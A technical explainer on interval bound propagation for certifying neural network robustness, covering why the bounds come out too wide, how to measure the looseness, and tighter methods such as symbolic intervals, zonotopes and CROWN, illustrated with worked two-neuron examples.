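# Reducing over-approximation error in interval bound propagation for neural network verification

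## How interval bounds are computed and why they come out too wide

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a method for proving that a neural network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given set. It starts with a lower and an upper bound on each input and uses them to compute bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. It is best known for its use in image classification, to prove that no small change to an image can change the label. IBP is fast, and in exact arithmetic it never proves anything false. However, its bounds are often much wider than the range of values the network can produce. The gap between these bounds and the tightest correct ones is called the over-approximation error, and when it is large, IBP may fail to prove properties that are true.

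Proofs matter because a search for bad inputs can miss ones that exist. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe a small convolutional network that seemed robust on an image of a handwritten "eight". They attacked the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the network's error. After 200 steps and ten random restarts, the network still classified the worst image found as an "eight". An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network classify the image as a "two".

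Ramon Moore's book *Interval Analysis* (1966) made computing with intervals a general tool for controlling numerical error, long before it was applied to neural network verification. Gowal and colleagues used interval arithmetic to train robust classifiers. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev did the same in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), starting from abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that runs a program on a description of many inputs instead of on a single input.

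### The robustness question

A classifier takes an image x, a list of pixel values, and returns a list y of scores called logits, one per class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Let t be the correct class, and suppose an adversary may change each pixel by at most ε, the perturbation radius. For pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε is usually a fraction such as 2/255. The permitted images form a box, a set in which each coordinate varies independently within its own interval. Here, each pixel's interval extends ε above and below its value in x. The classifier is robust at x if class t has the highest logit for every image in the box.

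The classifier is robust at x if, for each wrong class i, the difference y_i − y_t stays negative over the whole box. A proof therefore needs an upper bound on each difference, and it succeeds when all of these bounds are negative. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that with the tightest possible bounds, this test is exact for any continuous classifier, meaning the bounds are all negative if and only if the classifier is robust at x. With looser bounds, negative values still prove robustness, but a positive value is inconclusive. The paper gives an example of a small network in which y₂ − y₁ never rises above −0.3, so the network always predicts class 1, but IBP computes an upper bound of 0.6 and the proof fails.

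### The propagation rules

IBP needs a rule for linear layers and a rule for activation functions. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, it is convenient to describe the incoming box by its centre c and its radius r, the list of half-widths. The outgoing box has

- centre Wc + b
- radius |W|r

where |W| is the matrix W with a positive sign on every entry. The centre simply passes through the layer like any other input. As for the radius, a shift of up to r_j in input j moves output i by up to |W_ij|r_j, up or down, and in the worst case all the inputs push output i the same way. Convolutions are linear too, so the same rule covers them.

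The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never decreases, so its smallest output on an interval comes from the lower end and its largest from the upper end. IBP therefore maps [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same method works for sigmoid and tanh, which also never decrease. Gowal and colleagues note that using the centre and radius takes two matrix multiplications per linear layer, while using the two ends directly takes four. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

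One way to do the last step is to bound every logit separately and subtract the lower bound of y_t from the upper bound of y_i. This gives a valid upper bound on y_i − y_t, but it can be looser than necessary. Suppose the last hidden neuron h lies in [0, 1] and the two logits are y_t = h and y_i = h − 0.1. Separate bounds give 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 for the difference, although the difference is always −0.1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by folding the subtraction into the final linear layer and bounding y_i − y_t as a single linear function of the last hidden layer. In the example, h then cancels, the bound becomes −0.1, and the proof succeeds.

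### What the bounds do and do not establish

Bounds are sound if they contain every value that the network can produce on the input set. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that verification needs soundness because a proof that a property holds must cover every behaviour of the network. Both IBP rules are sound, and applying sound rules in sequence preserves soundness, so the final bounds are also sound.

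The argument that IBP is sound assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that, in general, IBP is not sound in practice for deployed networks. Even for a plain sum, the verifier computes bounds for its own order of additions, which the deployed network may not follow, and in floating-point arithmetic the order affects the result. This matters when someone presents a certificate as a guarantee about a running system. Over-approximation error is a separate problem and would exist even with exact arithmetic.

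A verifier that relies on sound but loose bounds is incomplete. It either proves the property or returns "unknown", which can happen even when the property is true (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*). Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a real counterexample. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and runs a fast incomplete method on each.

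The number of cases depends largely on how many ReLU neurons are unstable, meaning that their bounds before activation lie on both sides of zero. A stable neuron either passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero, so it is linear on the box. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives the worst-case complexity of exact verification as exponential in the number of unstable neurons. Each ReLU has two linear pieces, so thirty unstable neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Whether a neuron counts as unstable depends on the computed bounds as well as the network, so loose bounds also make later exact verification slower.

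Results on a test set usually come as two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier also proves robust at the stated ε. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier, so reports must name the one they used. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and certified it at ε = 2/255 in two ways. IBP alone gave a certified accuracy of 44.12%, while a mixed-integer programming solver, which is a complete method, gave 50.02%. Even the second figure may be slightly too low, because they allowed the solver ten minutes per image, fell back on a weaker method if it ran out of time, and counted any image still undecided as not robust.

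### Two neurons worked by hand

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show where the excess width comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−0.2, 0.2], and let

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + b)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b)
- y = h₁ + h₂

When b = 0, both sums have centre 0 and radius 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, so both neurons have the interval [−0.4, 0.4] before activation and [0, 0.4] after it. Adding the two post-activation intervals gives [0, 0.8] for y. But y cannot exceed 0.4. When both neurons are active, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 0.4. When only one is active, y is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 0.4. The exact range is [0, 0.4], half as wide as the IBP interval.

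With b = 1, the interval before activation is [0.6, 1.4] for both neurons. Neither can reach zero, so both are stable and the ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. The network is then a linear function, y = 2x₁ + 2, with exact range [1.6, 2.4], but IBP returns [1.2, 2.8].

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron before ReLU | [−0.4, 0.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| Each neuron after ReLU | [0, 0.4] | [0.6, 1.4] |
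| Output y by IBP | [0, 0.8] | [1.2, 2.8] |
| Exact range of y | [0, 0.4] | [1.6, 2.4] |

When b = 1, the only source of error is that IBP ignores the fact that the two neurons share their inputs. To reach 2.8, h₁ and h₂ must both equal 1.4, but no input can do this because the first requires x₂ = 0.2 and the second requires x₂ = −0.2. In the true function, the contributions of x₂ cancel. IBP takes absolute values before it adds, so x₂ adds 0.2 to the radius at h₁ and another 0.2 at h₂. Together these account for the entire difference between the IBP radius of 0.8 and the exact radius of 0.4.

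What numerical analysts call the dependency problem occurs when a variable appears several times in a computation and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as an independent variable (*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, 2026). Albarghouthi's smallest example is a network that computes x + (−x). For x in [0, 1], the output is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1].

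Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, work through a toy controller that steers an aircraft away from an intruder. Its inputs are a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. The hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, which are always positive, so both neurons are stable. The steering angle is the first minus the second, and the goal is to prove that it stays below 20. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] and [5, 11] for the neurons and [0, 22] for the steering angle, which is too wide to prove the property. The steering angle simplifies to x + 2y, whose range is [6, 16]. Wang and colleagues recover that range by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. This loses no precision here because a stable ReLU keeps a linear formula linear.

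Unstable ReLUs are the other source of error, and carrying formulas forward is not enough to remove it. Le and colleagues point out that at such a neuron the interval allows any input in [l, u] to be paired with any output in [0, u], which loses the relation between them. A linear relaxation keeps part of this relation by bounding the ReLU between two straight lines. In the network with b = 0, the upper line runs from (−0.4, 0) to (0.4, 0.4), which gives h₁ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.2 and h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.2. x₂ cancels in the sum, so y ≤ x₁ + 0.4 ≤ 0.6. The upper bound falls from 0.8 to 0.6 because the calculation now accounts for the shared inputs. The remaining error of 0.2 comes from bounding the two ReLUs separately. For example, at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0, the lines allow each neuron a value of 0.3, but both neurons output 0.2. Neither the intervals nor the linear relaxation can prove the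 true claim that y stays below 0.5, but treating the neurons' active and inactive cases separately would prove it.

Stable neurons don't make IBP tight. Mao and colleagues measure looseness by propagation tightness, the width of the smallest correct box divided by the width of the IBP box, and this ratio is 0.5 for both values of b. In absolute terms, the stable network's interval is 0.8 too wide, compared with 0.4 for the unstable network, where the ReLUs cut off the negative half of each interval. However, when the neurons are stable, a better method than IBP can find the exact range with little computation.

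The two sources also make each other worse. If the network with b = 1 has another neuron that computes ReLU(y − 1.5), the true range of that neuron's input is [0.1, 0.9], so it is always active. But the IBP interval for y gives an input range of [−0.3, 1.3], so the neuron counts as unstable. This happens only because IBP lost the relation between h₁ and h₂, and any method that uses these bounds has to relax the neuron or split on it.

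### How the error builds up over layers

The same loss can be described geometrically. As (x₁, x₂) ranges over its square, the pair (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) ranges over a diamond with corners at 0.4 and −0.4 on each axis. IBP can only store boxes, so it keeps the square around the diamond, which has twice the area. Half of that square, including the corner (0.4, 0.4) that gives the bound of 0.8, corresponds to no input. IBP then computes the next layer's bounds from the whole square, because the box doesn't record which points are unreachable.

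Numerical analysts call this loss the wrapping effect, because a set that is not a box has to be wrapped in one. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) lists it separately from the dependency problem. In a layered network the two are hard to separate, because once one layer's output is wrapped in a box, the next layer's bounds are computed as if related neurons were independent.

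Moore's standard illustration is a square rotated by 45 degrees: the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja et al., 2019) uses this example to explain why IBP bounds become loose in very deep networks: each layer rotates the box it receives, and IBP draws a new box around the result. The IBP rules give the same factor. Every entry of the rotation matrix is 1/√2 or −1/√2, so a radius of r in both coordinates becomes r/√2 + r/√2 = √2·r. For a general angle θ, the factor is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is largest at 45 degrees. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) follows a box of width 0.1 through eight 45-degree rotations. The true square returns to its starting position, still 0.1 wide, but the box redrawn after every rotation ends up 1.6 wide.

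This example is entirely linear, and multiplying the eight rotation matrices together first removes the error, because their product is the identity matrix, which leaves the box unchanged. Mao and colleagues state the general rule for networks without activation functions. For two layers, the smallest correct box has radius |W₂W₁|r, while the IBP box has radius |W₂||W₁|r. The IBP box can be wider because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. A real network has ReLUs between the matrices, so they can't all be multiplied together first.

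The growth is faster in more than two dimensions. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) analyse layers whose weights are random orthogonal matrices, the higher-dimensional counterpart of rotations and reflections. With n neurons per layer, each layer widens the IBP box by a factor of about √(2n/π). The smallest box containing the network's true outputs is only about √(2n/π) times as wide as the input box, however many layers there are. For n = 100 the factor is about 8, so after five layers the IBP box is some 4,000 times as wide as it needs to be. The theorem covers linear networks with random weights. ReLUs cut intervals down, as they did in the network with b = 0, and training changes the weights, so this figure doesn't predict the excess width for any particular classifier. But Krukowski and colleagues also report that IBP fails in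 practice to certify ordinarily trained networks.

How fast the bounds grow depends on the weights, so training can change it. Gowal and colleagues, who call the IBP bound "quite weak for general networks", trained their own networks with the bounds as part of the loss. For the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, IBP alone could not rule out errors on 68.44% of the test images, and the mixed-integer solver reduced this only to 67.96%. For handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the figures were 8.21% and 8.05%. The agreement is striking for so crude a method, but it does not show that the intervals are tight, because an interval can be several times too wide and still lie on the right side of zero.

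## Measuring how loose the bounds are and finding the cause

When IBP fails to prove a property, either the property is false or the bounds are too loose. It takes several measurements to determine which, and to find where any looseness comes from. The two that require the least computation use only values already available from the IBP pass.

### Box width

The width of a neuron's interval is its upper bound minus its lower bound. Plotting the average width layer by layer shows where the boxes grow. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) did this for untrained networks. With random weights centred on zero, the ReLU after each linear layer halves the width on average, so a layer with n inputs multiplies the average width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Under Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing the starting weights, this factor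 is √n/4, or 45.25 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. The growth can remain after training. *Certified Training* (2022) reports that most linear and convolutional layers widen boxes by a factor of between 10 and 100.

An interval's width includes the range that the network really covers, so width alone doesn't measure the error. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes the IBP box, the true range and the differences between logits all ten times as large, and IBP proves the same properties as before. Width is therefore most useful for comparing layers within one network, or for comparing the width of a logit difference's interval with its distance from zero. Shi and colleagues use "tightness" to mean the width itself, so readers need to check which quantity the word refers to in each paper.

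### The share of unstable neurons

An IBP pass also sorts the ReLU neurons into always active, always inactive and unstable ones. Verification tools start from this classification. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), for example, describes a tool that runs IBP first to find the unstable neurons and then computes tighter bounds where its linear relaxations need them.

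The share of unstable neurons varies greatly with training. *Certified Training* reports this share for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, averaged over layers and test images. It was 1.18% in a network trained on its own IBP bounds and 65.5% in one trained on PGD attacks.

These shares are upper limits, because loose bounds can make a stable neuron look unstable. To get a lower limit, one can run the network on many random points from the input box and count the neurons that are active at some points and inactive at others. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, used 50 random perturbations per image. For networks with certified training, the sampled share was very close to the IBP share, so nearly all the neurons classified as unstable under IBP were in fact unstable. A large difference between the two counts would suggest that loose bounds are inflating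 the IBP count, although 50 samples can also miss neurons that switch only in a small part of the box.

The count treats all unstable neurons alike, but a neuron with bounds [−0.01, 1] adds much less error to a linear relaxation than one with bounds [−1, 1]. One can weight each neuron by the product of the distances from zero to its two bounds, which is 0.01 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. This product is proportional to the area between the ReLU and its relaxation. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) used this weight to help choose which neuron a branch-and-bound verifier should split next. On one network for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this rule and an older one each certified 98.43% of images.

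More seriously, the count does not reflect error that arises without unstable neurons, as in the two-neuron network with b = 1.

### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness (τ) measures the error directly as the ratio of the exact width to the IBP width. For a network without activation functions, both widths can be computed from the weights.

For two linear layers, recall that the exact radius is |W₂W₁|r and the IBP radius is |W₂||W₁|r. The tightness of output i is therefore

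τᵢ = (|W₂W₁|r)ᵢ / (|W₂||W₁|r)ᵢ

Each entry (W₂W₁)ᵢⱼ is a sum of products (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ, one for each path from input j through a hidden neuron k to output i. The matching entry of |W₂||W₁| is the sum of the absolute values of these products, which is at least the absolute value of their sum. So τ is at most 1, and it falls below 1 when paths of opposite sign partly cancel. With more layers, the same argument gives |W_L⋯W₁|r for the exact radius and |W_L|⋯|W₁|r for IBP. Mao and colleagues prove this in their study of IBP training, and a 2026 revision of the paper added versions of all its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

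In the two-neuron network with b = 1, both neurons are always active, so the formula applies. The rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, 1). Then

- W₂W₁ = (2, 0), so the exact radius is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4
- |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2), so the IBP radius is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8

and τ = 0.5, which matches the intervals worked out earlier. The biases play no part, because they only move the centres. The perturbation radius cancels too, as long as both neurons stay active. The shape of the input box does matter: if x₁ and x₂ have different radii r₁ and r₂, then τ = r₁/(r₁ + r₂), which rises to 1 when x₂ is fixed.

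The main advantage of τ over box width is that rescaling a weight matrix doesn't change τ, because the rescaling multiplies both radii by the same factor.

### Local tightness for ReLU networks

With ReLUs in between, the smallest correct box is usually too expensive to compute. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness in the immediate neighbourhood of an input x. Unless some neuron's input is exactly zero at x, a small enough box around x leaves every neuron in its current state, and within that box the network is linear. Let Dₖ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of layer k that is active at x and a 0 for each inactive one. Local tightness is then

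τ(x) = (|W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁ W₁| 1) / (|W_L| D_{L−1} |W_{L−1}| ⋯ D₁ |W₁| 1)

where the final 1 in each bracket is a vector of ones and the division is separate for each output. The numerator is the rate at which the exact box starts to grow as ε rises from zero, and the denominator is the same rate for the IBP box. Neither requires multiplying out the matrices. The numerator is the sum of the absolute values of the output's gradient with respect to the input. The denominator comes from sending a vector of ones through the network with absolute weights, no biases and the inactive neurons switched off.

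Local tightness is exact only while no neuron changes state. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, only the first neuron is active at the point x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.1. The network is locally y = x₁ + x₂, so no terms cancel and τ(x) = 1. The true tightness is also 1 for any ε below 0.05. At ε = 0.2, both neurons are unstable. The IBP interval for y is then [0, 0.8] and the exact range is [0, 0.5], so the true tightness is 0.625.

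To measure the approximation's error, Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with exact values from a mixed-integer solver. They used small three-layer convolutional networks, trained on MNIST at ε = 0.05 with either IBP or PGD attacks. The mean relative error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and reached 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the error stayed below 0.3% for the PGD-trained network, while local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained network. These errors are small, but they were measured on small networks. Mao and colleagues argue that the approximation can be used more widely because only about 1% of neurons are typically unstable. That is true of IBP training, but 65.5% were reported unstable in a larger PGD-trained network, which is reason for caution with PGD training.

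A network with a low τ can still be easy to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared networks from different certified training methods at small radii, and the ones with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to zero. The relation was less clear at large radii. A high τ does not show that a network is robust either, because even the tightest possible bounds cannot certify a fragile network as robust.

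### Tightness at random initialisation

A network with random weights has very low tightness before training begins. Suppose that a network has two linear layers with n hidden neurons between them, and that all weights are independent normal variables with mean zero. Each entry of W₂W₁ is then a sum of n products with random signs. Most of the sum cancels, and its typical size grows only as √n. IBP removes the signs first, so its sum grows as n. Mao and colleagues derive the ratio of the expected radii:

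τ(n) = √π Γ((n+1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π/(2n))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. At n = 500 this gives about 0.056, so the IBP box is some 18 times too wide after two layers. The figure is a ratio of averages, which in general differs from the average of the ratio over many random networks.

The bounds get much looser with depth. For L linear layers whose narrowest hidden layer has n neurons, τ is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, which is less than 0.0002 for six layers and n = 500. Krukowski and colleagues found a growth factor of √(2n/π) per layer for random orthogonal weights. This equals 1/τ(n) for large n, so two different kinds of random weights lead to the same rate.

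ReLUs tighten the bounds a little because about half the neurons are inactive at any given input, which leaves half as many paths to cancel. For wide two-layer networks, τ is √2 (about 1.414) times as large as in the linear case. In simulations on MNIST, the factor was 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

The variance of the weights does not appear in any of these formulas, so smaller starting weights cannot raise τ. Shi and colleagues designed an initialisation that makes training more stable by scaling the weights so that the average box width stays constant from layer to layer. But when Mao and colleagues used it in increasingly deep networks, tightness still fell exponentially, while the loss computed from the IBP bounds hardly changed, so neither the width nor the loss would have revealed the fall.

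### The gap to a complete verifier

Certifying the same network twice, once with IBP and once with a complete verifier, is the measurement that takes the most computation and is closest to what users care about. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* makes this comparison for networks trained with CC-IBP, which mixes the outputs under attack with the IBP bounds. The middle column gives the result of taking the better of IBP and CROWN, a linear relaxation method. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

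| Data and ε | IBP | CROWN or IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.30% | 96.37% | 98.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP certifies none of the test images, although the network is provably robust on almost two thirds of them. At 8/255, IBP misses only 1.25 percentage points. A large gap does not mean the network is bad. In *Certified Training*, shrinking the training box quickly lowered IBP-certified accuracy but at first raised the accuracy certified by a complete verifier.

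A small gap can also mislead, because complete verifiers run out of time. The *CTBENCH* benchmark includes a CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD attacks. At ε = 2/255, the complete verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, yet 72.41% of the test images withstood a strong attack. If IBP also certifies none, the gap is zero, even though both results may be far below the true robustness. An attack is therefore worth running too. The share of images that survive it is an upper limit on true robustness, and the share the complete verifier certifies is a lower limit. For the benchmark's IBP-trained network at 8/255, these were 35.48% and 35.28%, so better bounds could add at most 0.2 points.

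Complete verifiers are too slow for routine use during development. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares many training settings with a fast incomplete verifier and assesses the final robustness with a complete one. The table suggests that IBP alone would be a poor choice for the fast step, since on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it would rank a good network no higher than a useless one.

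### Finding the cause and the remedy

If few neurons are unstable and τ is low, the error comes mainly from lost dependencies, and a method that keeps them, such as linear relaxation, can reduce it. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, derives a limit on the error that remains when the two lines bounding each activation are parallel. The limit depends on the distance between the lines. The lines coincide for a stable neuron, so only unstable neurons add to the limit.

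Two remedies that take more computation also keep dependencies. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes optimisation-based bound tightening, which finds each bound by minimising or maximising the neuron's input subject to constraints from earlier layers. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds combinations of neurons, for example those that the next layer's weights amplify most, which cuts off corners of the box that no input can reach. If retraining is possible, training on the IBP bounds raises τ directly. On a small CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a τ of 0.803 after IBP training and 0.001 after training on PGD attacks.

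If many neurons are unstable, the activations are the likely cause, but lost dependencies in earlier layers may have inflated the count. Recomputing the unstable neurons' bounds with a tighter method and counting again can show which is responsible. If the count falls sharply, the problem was lost dependencies. The verifier used for the table above already does this recomputation. It runs IBP on the whole network, then refines only the unstable neurons with α-CROWN, a linear relaxation method that also optimises the slopes of the bounding lines.

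If many neurons remain unstable and the network is fixed, the remedy is to split those neurons into their active and inactive cases. If the network can be retrained, training can make unstable neurons fewer or less harmful. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) trains networks to have more stable neurons, so an exact solver has fewer cases to check. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) instead penalises the area of each neuron's relaxation, which makes the network easier to verify with branch and bound.

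When a network has both problems, as many do, it makes sense to restore the dependencies first, because tighter bounds also leave fewer neurons to split. On the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, linear relaxation raises certified accuracy from zero to 52.37%, and branching adds another 11.41 points. These gains only roughly separate the effects of the two problems, because linear relaxation also recovers part of what IBP loses at each unstable ReLU.

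## Tightening the bounds of a network that cannot be retrained

With fixed weights, the only way to reduce over-approximation error is to do more computation for each input. The methods range from changing the last layer, which adds almost no computation, to searching millions of subproblems. The table lists the upper bound on y that each of the main methods proves for the two-neuron network.

| Method | b = 0 | b = 1 |
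|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Halving the range of x₂, then IBP on each half | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Symbolic intervals, zonotopes or CROWN | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Quadratic bounds on each ReLU | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| CROWN with DeepMIP's correction | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Splitting both neurons | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| True maximum | 0.4 | 2.4 |

### Merging the last layer

The step that takes the least computation is folding the logit difference y_i − y_t into the last linear layer, as Gowal and colleagues do. Let w_i and w_t be the weights of the two logits and r the radius of the last hidden layer. Bounding the logits separately gives the difference a radius of |w_i|r + |w_t|r, while folding gives |w_i − w_t|r. For each hidden neuron j, folding reduces the radius by 2·min(|w_ij|, |w_tj|)·r_j if the neuron's two weights have the same sign, and by nothing if the signs differ.

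The weights need subtracting only once per network, so the step adds almost no computation and there is no reason to omit it. It also helps tighter methods, and Zhang, Weng and colleagues recommend it for CROWN, their linear relaxation method, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). But merging only recovers cancellation in the last layer, and most of the error in a deep network builds up in earlier layers.

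### Symbolic intervals and fresh variables

Symbolic intervals, the method that Wang and colleagues used for the aircraft controller, allow terms to cancel in every layer. The method bounds each neuron's value with two linear functions of the network's inputs, a lower one and an upper one. To get the upper function of a neuron in the next layer, it takes the upper functions of the neurons with positive weights and the lower functions of those with negative weights, then collects the terms for each input. With b = 1, this gives the exact range [1.6, 2.4], as it does whenever every neuron is stable. However, each function needs a coefficient for every input, which is 3,072 coefficients for a CIFAR-10 image.

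At an unstable neuron, the ReLU isn't linear, so the method has to enclose it between two lines. If the neuron's bounds before activation are l < 0 < u, then

a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any a between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at l and u and is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). The lower line is valid for every such a, because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. With b = 0, the upper line is 0.5z + 0.2 for both neurons, which again gives the bound y ≤ x₁ + 0.4 ≤ 0.6.

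Once a neuron has different lower and upper functions, later layers can lose dependencies again. Suppose h = ReLU(z) with z in [−1, 1], so h lies between 0 and 0.5z + 0.5. Two later neurons compute p = ReLU(h + 1) and q = ReLU(h + 2). Both are stable, and q − p is always 1. But the upper bound on q − p is computed by subtracting the lower function of p, which is 1, from the upper function of q, which is 0.5z + 2.5. The result, 0.5z + 1.5, reaches 2 at z = 1, the same upper bound that IBP gives.

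The method prevents this by treating h as a fresh variable, as if it were another input, so q − p becomes (h + 2) − (h + 1) = 1. If any h remains at the end, the method replaces it with its bounds in terms of the real inputs. Adding more variables doesn't always help, because a fresh variable in a later layer stops earlier ones from cancelling. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, found that too many variables made the bounds much worse, so they gave variables to only a limited share of each layer's neurons, choosing those with the widest intervals.

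The test set was ACAS Xu, 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each. Checking four properties on each network gave 180 tasks, each limited to 60 seconds on a single processor thread. The tool solved 178 tasks in 53 seconds altogether. Without fresh variables, it solved 169 and took 1,391 seconds. The established verifier nnenum solved 175 in 1,048 seconds. These gains come from combining the bounds with input splitting on networks with five inputs, so they don't carry over directly to image classifiers.

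### Zonotopes

Zonotopes, also known as affine arithmetic, represent each neuron as c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + …, where every e is an independent unknown between −1 and 1 that different neurons can share. Each unstable neuron adds roughly one new e. A neuron's range is c plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Linear layers only add and scale coefficients, so they introduce no error.

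At an unstable ReLU, both bounding lines must have the same slope, u/(u − l). The neuron then follows the line halfway between them, plus a new unknown that covers the gap. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, this gives

- h₁ = 0.1 + 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃
- h₂ = 0.1 + 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₄
- y = 0.2 + 0.2e₁ + 0.1e₃ + 0.1e₄

The unknown e₂, which stands for x₂, cancels, so y lies in [−0.2, 0.6]. This interval is as wide as the IBP interval [0, 0.8], but both are sound, so y must lie in their overlap, [0, 0.6]. In the example with p and q, the whole expression for h cancels, so the zonotope gives exactly 1.

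The list of coefficients grows with each unstable neuron, so zonotopes require a lot of computation for networks with many such neurons. The parallel lines can also be less precise. They enclose an area of u|l|, while the best choice of a in the general formula encloses min(u, |l|)·(u + |l|)/2. The two areas are equal when u = |l|, but for a neuron with bounds [−0.01, 1] the parallel lines enclose almost twice as much.

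### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN finds an upper bound on an output by working backwards through the network. It first writes the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each unstable ReLU with its upper line if the coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. Multiplying by the previous weight matrix gives a linear function of the layer before. CROWN repeats these steps until only the inputs remain, then takes the function's maximum over the input box.

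At each step, CROWN adds up all the coefficients of a neuron before choosing a line for it. Paths of opposite sign therefore cancel, as they do when the last layer is merged. In the example, q − p reduces to h − h + 1, so CROWN does not have to choose a line. When all the neurons are stable, the procedure multiplies the weight matrices together and the bounds are exact. DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, uses the same two lines and the same backward substitution.

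The formula for the upper line uses l and u for every hidden neuron, and CROWN computes these with a separate backward pass for each neuron. Zhang and colleagues give the total number of operations as proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. IBP's matrix–vector products take about mn² operations, so for ten layers of 1,000 neurons CROWN needs roughly 10,000 times as many.

For the lower line, CROWN uses a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimises the enclosed area. Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that uses parallel lines, on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest radius that CROWN could certify, averaged across 100 images, was 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's, and CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long.

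Minimizing the area at each neuron doesn't guarantee the tightest bound on the output. In the two-neuron network with b = 0, u equals |l|, so the rule chooses a = 1. The lower bound on y is then (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which can be as low as −0.4, while IBP gives the exact minimum of 0. Neither method is always better, so it makes sense to compute both and keep the tighter bound.

### Optimising the relaxation

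α-CROWN optimises the slope a of each unstable neuron by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the optimisation can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. In the example, using the same slope a for every unstable neuron gives a lower bound of −0.4a on y, so a = 0 is best and gives the exact minimum. The upper bound doesn't depend on a, so it stays at 0.6.

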